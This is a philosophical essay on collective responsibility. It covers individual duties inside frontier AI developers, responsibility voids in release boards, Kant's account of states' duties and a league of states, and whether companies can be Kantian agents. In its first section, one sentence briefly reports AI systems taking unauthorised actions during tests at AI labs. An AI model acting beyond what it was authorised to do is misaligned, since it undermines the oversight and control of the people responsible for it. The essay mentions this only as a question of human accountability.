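If a developer has no duties of its own, its members' duties must be demanding enough to protect the public. Miller argues that they are, because working in an organisation increases what a person owes to others. Miller bases these duties on the member's own power to cause or prevent harm, whereas Collins derives them from the company's duty.

Part of her argument is about scale. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in a million. A person who uses it a few times a day can reasonably ignore the risk. If the model answers a hundred million requests a day, the people who release it can expect about a hundred dangerous answers daily. Organisations also divide decisions into parts, so each person has to work harder to find out what the organisation as a whole will do.

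In Miller's main example, three engineers review a cheap ignition switch for a car. One thinks it is unsafe, one has doubts, and the senior engineer insists it is safe. Company policy has them submit one joint report, which the senior engineer writes. The design executive relies on the report, and the board, which has to defer to the executive, approves the switch by nine votes to one. The board later triples production, and six drivers die. Miller faults the senior engineer for not reconsidering and doubters for not speaking up outside the formal channels. She also faults those who set up or knowingly kept a process without dissenting opinions or appeals.

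Applied to a frontier developer, this approach would give people roughly the following duties:

- **Directors** must look after the decision process itself, which Miller calls a caretaker duty. For example, they should make sure that dissenting test results reach them, and they should review a release when many more people start to use the model.
- **Safety officers** must look for harms that nobody assigned them to look for and tell the board how uncertain their tests are. If they cannot stop a dangerous launch, they should ask for that power.
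- **Engineers** must report their doubts and persist if the usual channel fails. They do not have to succeed. Miller imagines an engineer who repeatedly warns her superiors, writes to the board and publishes a blog post, until the company demotes her for it. Miller argues that this engineer is not to blame for the deaths.
- **Investors** do not appear in Miller's article, but the same reasoning applies to those who can replace directors or attach conditions to their money. A small shareholder who can do neither would owe much less.

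A mailroom worker who knew nothing about the release and could not have changed it would be blameless.

Suppose everyone in the company took all reasonable care and the model still caused serious harm. On Miller's view, nobody is to blame, but some duties remain. People can be obliged to repair a harm without being at fault, for instance because they are in the best position to repair it. A director who joined after the accident may have to vote for compensation. Everyone also has to learn from what happened. Miller thinks a plane crash with a new and unexpected cause may be excusable, but a second crash from the same cause probably means someone was careless.

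Fourie observes that nobody has attributed the unauthorised actions of AI systems in recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic to the companies or to the developers who set up the tests. An individualist would still ask whether particular people were responsible, starting with who designed each test environment, who approved it and what they knew.

### When no member seems responsible

The main reply to individualism is that sometimes no individual is responsible for an outcome, or for some feature of it. Such an outcome or feature is called a responsibility void. The release board with three conditions seems to produce one, since it released a model that every member opposed. Pettit used cases like this to argue that a group can be responsible when none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call this a "problem of no hands" and think he reached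 his conclusion too quickly.

Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, say that a person is responsible for an outcome if they can act intentionally and tell right from wrong, their conduct helped to cause the outcome, and they had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. On the release board, A doubted only the model's security. But A could have stopped the release by also voting against the safeguards, which B already opposed. So A is responsible unless it would have been wrong to vote against safeguards that A thought adequate.

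Braham and van Hees think tactical voting of this kind can be reasonable, in which case there is no void. Their view is less convincing for a safety board, because engineers and regulators may rely on the board's finding about each condition. If members have to report those findings honestly, the void remains.

Their simplest example of a void involves no vote. Two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, and they go to different ones. Neither is responsible for the missed meeting, because neither could have done anything to make it less likely.

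### The price of avoiding voids

Braham and van Hees prove that a procedure can rule out voids only at a price. They use three definitions:

- A procedure is complete if it never produces a void. For every feature of the outcome, at least one person is responsible.
- A procedure is uniform if it never fragments responsibility. Everyone who is responsible for any feature of the outcome is responsible for exactly the same features.
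- A dictator is someone who can bring about any of the possible outcomes, whatever the others do.

Their theorem says that if there are at least three possible outcomes, a procedure that is both complete and uniform must have a dictator.

A release board with three options illustrates fragmentation. The board can release a model to the public, release it only to vetted customers, or keep it in the company, and the chair's vote breaks ties. The chair votes for vetted customers, the second member for public release, and the third for no release, so the model goes to vetted customers. The second member is responsible for the model leaving the company, because she could have voted to keep it there. She is not responsible for the public not getting it, because her vote made that less likely. The third member is responsible for the public not getting the model, but not for it leaving the company.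 Only the chair is responsible for both. If she had decided alone, she would have had all the responsibility.

Fragmentation makes it harder to say who owes more for a bad outcome, because one first has to decide which features of the outcome matter most. Anyone who wants to avoid blame can dispute that decision. Braham and van Hees still prefer fragmentation to a dictator or a void, because a dictator concentrates power and makes less use of what other people know, while a void can let culpable managers escape blame. Fragmentation may also just reflect people's different roles.

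The theorem shows that every procedure without a dictator produces a void or fragmentation in some possible case, but not how often this will happen. A procedure can still exclude voids if it tolerates fragmentation. The theorem does not apply to a plain yes-or-no vote, which has only two outcomes. It also treats any set of possible outcomes as a feature that someone should be responsible for, including sets that nobody would care about, although the proof does not need all of these sets.

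The result does not prove that groups can be responsible either. Braham and van Hees assume that responsibility falls on individuals, and they acknowledge that the result could be read as showing the limits of that assumption. But even if no individual is responsible for a bad outcome, showing that a group is responsible requires a further argument.

### Responsibility for the procedure

An individualist can reply that some voids come from bad luck, as with the two friends (at least the first time), and others from bad design, as with the release board's rule. Whoever wrote that rule could have added a final vote on the release or allowed unanimous opposition to stop it, so someone had failed earlier even if the members did nothing wrong on the day.

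The formal definition in *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) makes this reply more precise. Under it, a person is responsible for a harm only if they had an option that would have prevented it whatever the others did. This is stricter than Braham and van Hees's test, which requires only an option less likely to contribute to the harm.

Jiang and Naumov imagine two factories on a river, each with 20 kg of a pollutant, when 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. If the factories decide at the same time and both dump, neither is responsible, because neither could have saved the fish alone. If factory B decides after A and knows that A has held back, B can save the fish and is responsible if it dumps. If A dumps first, neither factory is responsible for the dead fish. But A is responsible for leaving nobody responsible, because if it had held back, B would have been responsible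 for any harm. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. In their everyday example, nobody reviews a conference paper because the programme chair never assigned it to anyone, and the chair is responsible for there being no reviewer to blame.

They prove that if several agents each act once, in a fixed order and knowing the earlier choices, someone is always responsible at some level for an avoidable harm. With three agents, that level may be as high as third-order responsibility. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) considers a case with three polluting factories and similarly finds that simultaneous decisions are probably the worst arrangement for enforcing individual responsibility.

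Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, prove that if the participants have perfect information, a procedure avoids all responsibility gaps exactly when it is an "elected dictatorship". *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) treats having several people responsible for the same outcome as a defect. That may be a good reason to avoid overlapping roles, but a developer might reasonably accept the overlap so that several people can each stop a dangerous launch.

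These results support having people approve a release in turn, with the last person able to see the earlier findings and stop the release. They do not show that the person who caused a gap is to blame for it. Factory A knew what its pollutant would do, but the person who wrote a release rule may have taken every care and still not foreseen how it would fail. If everyone else was careful too, the individualist has to accept that nobody is to blame, while a defender of corporate duties can still say that the company failed in its duty.

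Whether only individuals bear duties may make little difference to compensation, since individualists can also support a law that makes the company pay. It matters more to victims who want someone to admit having wronged them. If everyone involved was careful, an individualist can identify such a person only if duties depend on the facts rather than on what people could have known.

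## Kant on the external duties and political autonomy of states

In his writings on law, Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) describes duties that a bearer can fulfil without any good motive, and he counts states among the bearers. He therefore does not side with Velasquez, who argued that companies have no duties because they have no minds, or with Miller, who thought that groups cannot by themselves care about other people, although his famous view that an action has moral worth only if it is done from duty might suggest that he would.

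### Duties that do not depend on motive

Kant explains external duties in the introduction to *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). He writes that lawgiving makes an action a duty and supplies an incentive for doing it. In ethical lawgiving, the incentive must be the thought that the action is a duty. Juridical lawgiving allows any incentive that works, such as fear of a penalty. Other people can make someone act, but they cannot make him act from duty, so only juridical lawgiving can come from outside the person. Kant calls the duties it creates external duties.

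The law can require a merchant to deliver a cargo he has contracted to deliver, and he fully complies even if he delivers only because he fears a lawsuit. Ethically, he should also deliver because he promised, but no court can enforce that motive. Kant goes further in his definition of right, the part of morality that deals with claims people can enforce against one another. Under that definition, a man who is indifferent to his neighbour's freedom, or even wishes to destroy it, does the neighbour no wrong as long as he doesn't interfere with it.

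The boundary is not always clear. Helping the needy is an outward act, yet Kant assigns it to ethics because he thinks nobody else can impose it. Willaschek, in *Why the Doctrine of Right does not belong in the Metaphysics*, argues that Kant divides duties in several ways and fails to fit the divisions into one system. Still, the contrast between imposing an act and imposing a motive is clear enough for the question about groups.

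To have an external duty, an agent must be able to grasp what a law requires and choose whether to comply, but it does not need a conscience. Kant even thought that a people of devils could set up a good state, provided they had understanding.

Kant does not himself use this point to argue that groups have duties. The argument answers the individualists' objection that groups have no conscience, but not Velasquez's objection that they cannot really choose. Even the devils in Kant's example have minds, and Velasquez denies that groups do.

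### The state as a moral person

Kant holds that a state chooses through its institutions. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* he gives the state three authorities: a legislature that makes general laws, an executive that governs under them, and courts that apply them to cases. A state has its autonomy through these authorities, which for Kant means that it forms and preserves itself under laws of freedom. This political autonomy belongs to a people that lives under its own laws, unlike the autonomy in Kant's ethics, which belongs to a rational will that gives itself the moral law.

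Kant values the separation of powers for a reason that resembles French's interest in decision structures. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he compares government to a logical inference, in which a general rule and its application to a case are different steps. A ruler who both makes and executes the laws treats the public will as his private will, and Kant calls such a government despotic. In a republic, the citizens are free, equal and subject to one common legislation, and different people make and execute the laws.

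Kant also calls the state a moral person. The seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf had already described it as a compound moral person, a conception that the historian of political thought Ben Holland has studied. "Moral" here is the opposite of "physical", the word Kant uses for a human ruler, and does not mean "good". In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, a state is a moral person in relation to other states, living among them as people would live without a common law.

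In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant forbids one state to acquire another by inheritance, exchange, purchase or gift, which were normal ways for European dynasties to gain territory. He says a state is a society of human beings that nobody but the state itself may command. He compares it to a tree with its own roots, and argues that grafting it onto another state turns a moral person into a thing. A prince may inherit the right to rule a second kingdom, but he does not thereby acquire the kingdom itself. Kant similarly objects to princes who hire out their troops to fight someone else's enemy, because they use up their subjects like objects.

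That prohibition is one of six rules with which the essay opens. The others tell states:

- not to sign a peace treaty while secretly keeping back a reason for the next war
- to abolish standing armies over time
- not to borrow money for their struggles with other states
- not to interfere by force in another state's constitution
- not to use methods in war, such as assassination, that would make later trust impossible

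In *Perpetual Peace*, Kant allows states to delay abolishing their standing armies, ending borrowing for external affairs, and restoring the independence of states they have already acquired, provided that they do not abandon the aim. The other preliminary articles apply immediately. Most of the articles require only outward conduct, so a state that disbands its army to save money has complied with the article on armies.

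An individualist could say that these are duties of rulers. Kant partly supports this reading when he calls secret reservations in a treaty beneath the dignity of a ruler. But he distinguishes the state from its ruler in his remark about the inherited kingdom, and a treaty would be of little use if it lapsed whenever a king died. Ludwig could still accept all this and analyse "the state signed" as a statement about officials acting in their roles. Kant shows why law has to treat the state as one party that persists while its officials change, but he does not prove that this party is anything over and above its officials and citizens.

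### From lawless individuals to lawless states

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Social and Political Philosophy*, Kant held that every rational being has an innate right to freedom and a duty to enter a civil condition, a life under common public law, in order to realise and preserve that freedom. He calls the absence of such law the state of nature. For individuals, the argument for leaving it runs roughly as follows:

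1. Each person has a right to be free from subjection to other people's choices.
2. People cannot avoid one another for ever, because the earth is a sphere with a limited surface.
3. Without common laws and judges, each must decide for himself what belongs to him and what his neighbours owe him. Even good-natured people who love justice will sometimes disagree.
4. A neighbour who accepts no common law is therefore a standing threat, even if he has not yet harmed anyone.
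5. Anyone may require such a neighbour either to enter a common legal order or to move away.

The last step permits force. Nobody has to wait for an attack, because the neighbour already wrongs others by leaving them without security.

Kant's argument about states starts like his argument about individuals but reaches a different conclusion. States without a common law also harm one another merely by being neighbours, and each can and ought to demand that the others join it in a constitution resembling a civil one. They have no court, so they pursue their rights by war, but victory does not settle who was right. A peace treaty ends one war and leaves each state the judge in its own case, free to find a pretext for another. Kant concludes that reason rules out war as a way of pursuing rights and makes peace an immediate duty. Since peace needs a treaty among peoples, states must form a special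 federation that aims to end all wars.

Kant's federation of states has no army and no power to compel its members. He says the natural law that requires individuals to leave the lawless condition cannot apply to states in the same way. States already have a legal constitution inside their borders, so they have "outgrown" the right of others to force them under a wider one.

Two pages later Kant seems to change his mind. He writes that, according to reason, states can escape lawlessness only by giving up their wild freedom, as individuals do, and forming a state of peoples that would eventually include everyone. But states do not want this, so in place of a world republic there can be only a "negative surrogate", an expanding league that holds back war but is always in danger of failing.

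The passage has troubled Kant's readers ever since. He seems to say that reason requires a world republic, and then to excuse states from forming one because they don't want it. He attacks exactly this kind of argument in other writings.

### Kleingeld's reading

On the usual interpretation, Kant wants a voluntary league of states and rejects a world federation as dangerous, unrealistic and incoherent. Pauline Kleingeld argues in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004) that he wants both. On her reading, states should form a voluntary league now. A federation with power to enforce its laws remains the ideal, but states may join it only voluntarily.

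She points out that Kant once accepted the full comparison between states and individuals. In essays of the 1780s he wanted states to enter a federation with laws and the power to enforce them. By 1795 he had seen that individuals leaving the state of nature have no legal order to lose, whereas a state forced into a federation already has one. The strongest individuals may well write the laws and rule badly, but Kant holds that any legal order is better than none, and a bad one can be reformed from within. In a forced federation, the strongest states would set the terms, and they might be less just than the states they absorbed. They could even destroy the institutions through which a people makes its own laws.

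Kleingeld thinks the danger of bad consequences cannot be Kant's main reason for opposing the use of force to make states join a federation. If it were, he would have to allow a group of decent republics to force a brutal dictatorship into their federation, since the people there would probably gain freedom, and he plainly does not support this. On her reading, he objects to the coercion itself. A state is a union of individuals under common laws, ideally laws they give themselves, so forcing it into a larger state violates the autonomy of those individuals and of the people they form together.

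Kleingeld applies this even to people who have no say in their government. They may want to get rid of their dictator but not want to join a particular federation with its own idea of justice. Outsiders who bring them into it for their own good act paternalistically. She mentions the armies of revolutionary France, the Soviet Union and the United States as powers that tried and failed to bring their own version of republican or democratic government to others.

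She also finds the reason in Kant's preparatory notes for the essay. He writes there that states may resist others who try to force them into a federation because, unlike individuals in the state of nature, they already have public law within them.

Kleingeld stresses that the ban on forcing states into the league holds whatever a state's reason for refusing, even a selfish or muddled one. But any state that stays out, for instance because its rulers enjoy acting without constraint, still fails in its duty to join. Other states must tolerate its refusal but need not approve of it.

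This reading also explains a sentence that many have taken to show that Kant thought a state made up of states was impossible. He says that many peoples within one state would form only one people, which would be a contradiction. H. B. Nisbet's widely used translation has Kant say that the idea of an international state is itself contradictory. Kleingeld replies that the contradiction is with the subject Kant is discussing, international law. International law presupposes several states, so its founding principle cannot be a condition in which there is only one. If Kant had thought the idea incoherent, he would hardly have gone on to call the world republic correct in theory.

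Kleingeld's interpretation works least well for dictatorships. Political autonomy explains well why nobody may force a working republic into a federation. But a people under a dictator does not give itself laws, so the autonomy that outsiders must respect is its chance to do so later, and meanwhile the dictator is protected from intervention. Kleingeld allows that one may reject Kant's strong conclusions about non-intervention. She claims that his reasoning is consistent, which is easier to defend than the claim that it is right.

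### Would a world state be better?

Otfried Höffe and other philosophers think Kant's principles should have led him to endorse a federation with coercive powers. They also point out that states could give up part of their sovereignty, the right to settle disputes by force, and keep control of their internal affairs, much as the American states did. On Kleingeld's reading, Kant need not disagree that such a federation is the goal. He says in *The Metaphysics of Morals* that a state covering too much of the earth would become impossible to govern, so perpetual peace can never be fully achieved, but that states can keep getting closer to it and have a duty to do so. The dispute with Höffe is then mostly about whether the goal makes it permissible to force unwilling states to join.

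Thomas Carson openly accepts compulsion. In an essay on what Kant should have said, he argues that a world government would need neither democracy everywhere nor the consent of every nation. Agreement among the great powers, or among all the nuclear powers, would be enough. They could then compel the rest, and even while the new government was forming, its forces would be strong enough to defeat any national army. Kleingeld answers that if a few heavily armed states compel all the others, the citizens of the compelled states lose all their political autonomy.

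That answer is strong against Carson's proposal as a correction of Kant, but weaker against someone who cares more about nuclear war than about Kant, because a people killed in a nuclear war also loses its autonomy. Carson's proposal also has a practical difficulty, because the powers that would compel other states are the ones whose conduct most needs a check, and it is hard to see who would check them.

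Kleingeld (2006), in *Defending the Plurality of States*, describes how Anacharsis Cloots, a Prussian contemporary of Kant who took part in the French Revolution, wanted to abolish separate states. Cloots argued that people form a state to escape insecurity, but that having many states only moves the insecurity to the borders. He thought federations could not solve this, because nobody can enforce federal laws if the members stay sovereign, and members that give up their sovereignty are no longer states. He therefore wanted a single republic of individuals with one elected legislature for the whole world, and he hoped to get there by enlarging France, beginning with Belgium.

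Cloots's question is a good one for anyone who thinks states can bear duties, because he sees states only as obstacles between individuals and the law they need. Kant's reply can be pieced together from his remarks on "universal monarchy", a state that grows by absorbing others, which he expects to end in soulless despotism and the peace of a graveyard. His objection is to the absorption itself, so it applies even to the republic Cloots wanted. The Belgians had not asked to become French, and that has to matter in a theory that starts from self-government.

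Alyssa Bernstein raises a narrower objection to Kleingeld. She agrees that Kant rejects war as a means to peace, but she doubts that the wrongness of paternalism explains why states may not force one another into a federation. Her doubt has some merit, because when Kant lets an individual force his neighbour into a legal order, the individual acts for his own security, not the neighbour's good. A state could give the same reason for coercing a dangerous neighbour, and the charge of paternalism would then not apply. Kant also lets states combine against what he calls an unjust enemy, a state whose declared policy would make peace impossible if everyone followed it. After the war, they may even have the defeated people adopt a new constitution that makes them less inclined to fight.

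Kleingeld has replied to Bernstein that Kant's ban on forcing states into a federation allows no exceptions. The case of the unjust enemy does not refute that reply, because the victors may stop an aggressor but may not abolish its state, absorb it into their own or, on this reading, force it to join a federation. Her argument would probably be stronger if it relied less on paternalism and more on her other point, that a people under laws imposed by outsiders no longer governs itself, whatever the outsiders' motive. But the defeated state's new constitution is hard to reconcile even with that point, since a people that adopts a constitution in the presence of a victorious army is not obviously giving itself laws.

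### What a league without force can do

The duty to join a league may be worth little if nobody can compel its members. Friedrich Gentz objected in 1800 that states will keep a voluntary treaty only as long as none of them has both the will and the power to break it, and in that case there would have been peace without the treaty. States that later want a war can leave the league, as some left the League of Nations in the 1930s.

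Kant says little about how his league would work, and Kleingeld admits that Gentz was right to complain about this. *The Metaphysics of Morals* outlines a congress to which states bring their disputes for arbitration, and which they may dissolve at any time. Kleingeld thinks such a congress could help, because states in a quarrel would not have to find a mediator in the middle of a crisis, and states that wanted a way out of a war would have one. A fair test of Gentz's objection would also have to count the wars that mediation prevented or shortened, which are harder to see than the failures.

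Kant also relies on gradual change. He expects states to join from self-interest, because wars become increasingly expensive. He also thinks citizens who have to fight in a war and pay for it are slower to start one than a ruler who sacrifices nothing. Fewer wars leave more money and attention for education and reform, and better-governed states keep the peace more easily. Eventually, their peoples may agree closely enough on principles of law to want a federation that can enforce them. At one point, Kant thought this might take thousands of years.

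According to Kleingeld, the duty would still hold in a world of peaceful republics, because honest republics, like honest people, can be blind to their own prejudices and disagree about what justice requires. Kant thinks this is why people need a state.

### Is the obstacle sovereignty or self-government?

Katrin Flikschuh instead locates the obstacle to force in the concept of a sovereign state. She describes a sovereignty dilemma in Kant. If states are like persons, they need a common authority that can compel them, but because they are sovereign, nobody has the authority to do so. On her reading, this dilemma would arise even if no people had ever governed itself. Kleingeld treats sovereignty as something a people holds for the sake of its self-government, so a people that governs itself may decide to share it.

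Arthur Ripstein points to property as a difference between individuals and states. Individuals need a common judge partly because they acquire things. Someone who fences off a field claims to bind everyone else by his own decision, and only a public authority can make such a claim binding on all. On Ripstein's interpretation, a state's territory is more like its body than like a field that a farmer owns. States still quarrel over borders, but they lack one of the reasons individuals have to enter a state, and a court to settle disputes may be enough for them. This explains why Kant can be content with a congress, but it explains less well why he also calls the world republic correct in theory.

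A stricter reading of Kant is also possible. If a people is a body that continues through the generations, then the citizens alive today hold its independence in trust and perhaps have no right to vote it away. A referendum then could not dissolve the state into a larger one, just as a person could not sell himself into slavery. Kant's insistence that states may leave the congress whenever they like fits this reading, but his remarks in favour of a state of peoples do not. The comparison with slavery is also weak when a people transfers only some powers to a federation in which it keeps a vote.

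On both Kleingeld's reading and the strict one, a state has a duty to join a league, but no other state may force it to. Kleingeld's reading adds a duty to work towards a federation that the state's people could one day accept.

### A duty that no one may enforce

That duty belongs to the state itself, since no citizen can sign the treaty or submit a border dispute to arbitration. Kleingeld still thinks citizens and politicians should work towards the league. The duty also seems to be directed, or owed to other states, because Kant says each state can and ought to demand that the others enter a common constitution with it. A state that refuses leaves its neighbours insecure, and they can complain that it wrongs them. They may argue with it, offer it inducements and defend themselves if it attacks, but may not conquer it to make it join.

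So a group can have a duty of its own even if no one may force it to fulfil it. If a state owed it to others to join a treaty on frontier AI, for example, it would still have that duty even if no one had the right to force it to join.

One objection is that an external duty to join the league contradicts itself if other states may not enforce it. Kant says in *The Metaphysics of Morals* that a right and the authority to coerce mean the same thing. If other states may not coerce a state into joining, they seem to have no right that it join, and its duty must be an ethical one. An ethical duty demands the right motive, so the state would need something like a conscience after all, and the argument for the lower threshold would no longer apply.

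Part of the answer is that a duty can be of the enforceable kind even when nobody is there to enforce it. Kant says that keeping a contract remains a duty of right even when the promisor need not fear compulsion. But the other party to the contract would be entitled to use compulsion if it were available. States have no such entitlement, so the example does not quite fit their case.

A better one comes from Kant's essay on theory and practice (1793). Arguing against Thomas Hobbes, Kant holds that a people has rights against its head of state that it can never lose, although these are not rights to coerce him. If someone else had the authority to compel the head of state, that person would be the real head, and the same question would arise about him. So Kant already accepts that one party can owe another outward treatment that nobody may force it to give.

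Kant also discusses a servant whose yearly wage has lost much of its value by the time his master pays it. The servant has a claim in fairness to the difference, but no court can award it, because the contract did not provide for it. Kant calls this a right without coercion, but a right only in a wide and ambiguous sense, so the example helps the objector as much as the defender of the league.

The contradiction is therefore real if "external duty" means a duty that someone may enforce here and now, but not if it means a duty that prescribes conduct and leaves the motive open. The duty to join the league fits the second meaning well. A state fulfils it by joining and bringing its disputes to arbitration, even if it does so only because wars are expensive. Kant thinks a truly lasting peace needs good dispositions, but on Kleingeld's account those are the dispositions of the individuals in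 the member states.

The lack of enforcement may also be temporary. Kant calls all international right provisional until states have left the state of nature. If peoples agreed to form a federation with courts and the power to carry out their judgements, it could enforce duties that states can now only demand of one another. Until then, each state judges for itself whether it has done enough. Two states may each sincerely believe that the other is refusing fair terms, and Kant gives them no way to settle the question except to keep talking.

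## Whether Kant's account extends to companies

Kant writes of states as agents that make promises, wrong one another and adopt maxims. He gives no comparable account of companies, so philosophers who apply his ethics to business have had to argue for the extension themselves, and they disagree about whether it works.

### Group maxims

A maxim is the rule an agent actually acts on, such as "I keep my word even when it costs me money." According to Kant, an incentive like greed or fear cannot by itself make a free agent act. The agent must incorporate the incentive into a maxim, which means adopting a policy of acting on it. Kant scholars call this the Incorporation Thesis.

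MacArthur (2019), in *Kantian Group Agency*, builds an account of organised groups on this thesis. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. For Kant, agents act by taking an incentive into a maxim.
2. The members of an organised group can deliberate about what the group has reason to do, in much the same way as one person deliberates.
3. When they decide, the group adopts a maxim of its own.
4. The group as such is morally responsible for acting on that maxim.

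Suppose the members of a university department vote that the department will formally object to an administration plan. Each member then has a reason not to disavow the objection when an administrator asks about it. The group's maxim shapes what its members do in their roles, including those who voted against it.

MacArthur sets at least two conditions for calling a maxim the group's own. The members must have freely agreed to join and to how the group decides, and the proceedings must be open enough for them to know what they are choosing. A release board that votes without seeing the test results would fail the second condition. Mixed motives don't prevent a group from having its own maxim, since Kant thinks individuals nearly always have them too.

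She also points out that Kant meant the moral law to hold for all rational beings. He even imagined such beings on other planets who could think only aloud. So his theory can hardly exclude companies just because they are not human.

MacArthur was answering Altman (2007), who argues in *The Decomposition of the Corporate Body* that a company has no collective intention beyond the intentions of the people who act for it, and therefore has no moral obligations. Altman also gives a specifically Kantian reason, which is that a business has no inclinations and cannot reason, so the moral law has nothing to constrain. A company's policies are more like laws, which encourage or discourage conduct but cannot determine a person's maxim. Two engineers may follow the same testing policy, one because she cares about the public and the other because she wants her bonus. Altman concludes that business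 ethicists must either apply Kant to individual businesspeople and give up collective responsibility, or judge companies by some other moral theory.

The case of the engineers shows that a policy does not fix an individual's maxim. MacArthur can accept this, because her claim is about the group's maxim. Altman's point about inclinations is harder to answer. MacArthur notes that God, for Kant, is a moral agent without a sensible nature. But Kant also thinks that "ought" does not apply to a perfectly good will, because nothing in it opposes the moral law, so the example does not show that an agent without inclinations can have duties. Her claim that groups have interests is a better reply. A company that would earn more by skipping a test has an incentive to break its own rule, whether or not anything in the company feels tempted.

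Kendy Hess argues in *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* (2018) that firms can meet even demanding standards of Kantian agency without consciousness. On her view, they can give themselves principles that everyone could adopt, and act on them. She argues that they do not need feelings of their own, because they can use what their members learn through empathy.

Even if companies have no maxims, they might still have external duties, because these do not depend on motive. But companies would have to be able to choose, and Velasquez denies that they can.

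### The corporate autonomy problem

If MacArthur and Hess are right, a new difficulty arises. Kant holds that a being able to govern itself by moral principles is an end in itself, which others must respect unconditionally. If companies can govern themselves this way, they seem to have the basic rights of persons, including rights to life and liberty, and breaking up a monopoly would be something like killing a person. Rehg (2022), in *Business Firms as Moral Agents*, calls this difficulty the corporate autonomy problem.

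Many philosophers would reply that companies cannot suffer, but Rehg thinks this reply is of little use to a Kantian, because Kant bases moral status on rational nature and not on the human body. Hess (2013) argues in *If You Tickle Us* that even sophisticated moral agency does not make a company the kind of person that has such rights. A Kantian has to explain why companies would have moral agency without these rights when human beings have both.

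In a related objection, Altman argues that if companies had Kant's duties, they would have a duty not to commit suicide, yet a company does nothing wrong by deciding to dissolve itself. MacArthur replies that Kant counts this duty among those that people have to themselves as animals, and companies are not animals. This explains why a company may dissolve itself, but not why a court may dissolve a company that wants to continue.

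Wringe (2014), in *May I Treat A Collective As A Mere Means?*, illustrates the problem with Murder Inc., an American crime syndicate responsible for over a thousand killings. Kant forbids treating humanity merely as a means, and he tends to use "humanity" and "rational nature" interchangeably. Murder Inc. could set itself goals, such as expanding in California, and find ways to achieve them. If that is enough to give it a rational nature, people might owe it some of what they owe one another, perhaps even help when it cannot pay its hitmen. Kantians can't easily exclude it on the grounds that its purposes are evil, since most of them think that nobody may use even a wicked person merely as a means.

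Wringe's other main example is a committee whose rules prevent it from consenting to its own dissolution. On one common reading of Kant, we use someone merely as a means when we treat them in a way they could not consent to. Anyone who tries to get the committee dissolved would therefore be using it merely as a means, yet trying to dissolve it seems perfectly permissible. Every member could consent to the plan, so the person need not be using the members merely as a means either. If the committee did have a claim to respect, a developer could presumably protect itself from regulators by writing a similar rule into its articles.

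Wringe also denies that having duties is enough to deserve respect. An agent deserves respect, he argues, only if its ends create duties for others simply because they are its ends. A chemical company may have a duty not to poison a river, but everyone else already had that duty, whatever the company's ends. If that is right, a company can be a duty-bearer without being an end in itself. Wringe still sees a problem for Kant, whose principle appears to protect every rational agent. He thinks Kantians must either stop taking talk of group agency literally or base the ban on using people merely as means on something other than rationality alone.

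Rehg proposes a way to treat companies as agents within a Kantian framework. On this account, companies are derivative agents because they consist of other agents who cooperate for particular ends. They are therefore not ends in themselves and have no basic moral rights. Rehg borrows the philosopher Stephen Darwall's distinction between the respect people owe to persons as such and the esteem they give for good conduct or character. A company that governs itself well deserves esteem as an achievement of its members, but a criminal organization such as Murder Inc. does not.

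The argument is more convincing when it relies on the fact that companies are made up of people than when it relies on the fact that they were created for a purpose. A child conceived to donate bone marrow to a sibling was also created for a purpose, and has the same rights as any other child. A company differs from that child because people who already have full moral status do its reasoning, and they keep that status when the company ends.

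### What people owe to organisations

Companies still seem to have some claims but not others, a status that Lovett and Riedener call fragmented in *Group Agents and Moral Status* (2021). Nobody would take Goldman Sachs seriously if it demanded the vote, or Standard Oil if it argued that breaking it up would violate its right to life. But someone who promises the University of Oxford to set up a graduate programme and then goes on holiday instead seems to wrong the university. And a successful lawyer who grew up in an orphanage may owe it gratitude when it runs short of money.

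People don't owe these things to particular members of the organisation. The university still has a claim even if all the staff who accepted the promise have left, and the promiser couldn't make amends by stocking its members' private wine collections. The claims can't be based on the organisation's own agency either, since that would apparently also give it the right to vote and a right to life.

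Lovett and Riedener assume that organisations are not conscious and so have no welfare. They argue that people have an interest in taking part in successful group action, provided they do so willingly. Breaking a promise to a university makes it harder for the university to act successfully, which harms the people who act through it. The claims therefore belong to those people, and the university only appears to have claims of its own. On this view, breaking up Standard Oil damages Rockefeller's great project, but the interests of customers and competitors outweigh his.

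This fits the cases well, but it has an awkward consequence that Lovett and Riedener do not discuss there. If everyone at a warehouse resents working there and stays only for the pay, the interest in willing participation disappears, yet a supplier who breaks a promise to the warehouse still seems to have wronged someone. Perhaps the supplier has harmed the workers' interest in their wages, but then that interest has to explain part of the wrong that Lovett and Riedener explain by the interest in taking part in group action.

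Rehg's account and theirs both allow a developer to have duties, but neither gives it a right to exist. A company therefore cannot demand a person's rights in return for accepting a person's obligations.

### Could a company claim the protection of a state?

Kleingeld argues that forcing a state into a wider legal order violates its people's political autonomy. A developer that objects to a licensing law might borrow this argument. It could say that it also has a constitution, which its members accepted, and makes decisions through its own procedures, so no one should be allowed to force it to submit to a regulator.

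Kant's own remarks suggest that he would have rejected the comparison between companies and states. He forbids one state to absorb another, but in *The Metaphysics of Morals* he allows a state to abolish knightly orders and take back church estates, provided that it compensates the living beneficiaries. A later appendix extends this to charitable foundations. Kant denies that any founder can bind later generations forever.

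In *Kant Incorporated* (2025), Garrath Williams gives another reason to be suspicious of companies. The people who act for a corporation use its legal powers without the liability they would face as private individuals. A director who borrows on behalf of a company, for example, does not normally have to repay the loan if the company fails. Williams sees this as a threat to what Kant calls innate equality, under which no citizen may have greater legal rights than another. He concludes that a corporation must never be merely a means for people to pursue their private ends.

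The rest of the case against the developer is an inference from these sources. MacArthur says that the state's power to enforce law makes it a unique kind of group agent, but leaves its similarities to other groups for further work. Kleingeld's argument concerns only states.

A state contains a public legal order. Its courts settle, for everyone in the territory, who owns what and who has wronged whom. If a conqueror abolishes the state, its people lose the institutions that secure their rights and let them make laws. A company exists under such an order, which allows it to own property, make contracts and sue. If a court winds it up, its employees can still claim their unpaid wages and vote in the next election.

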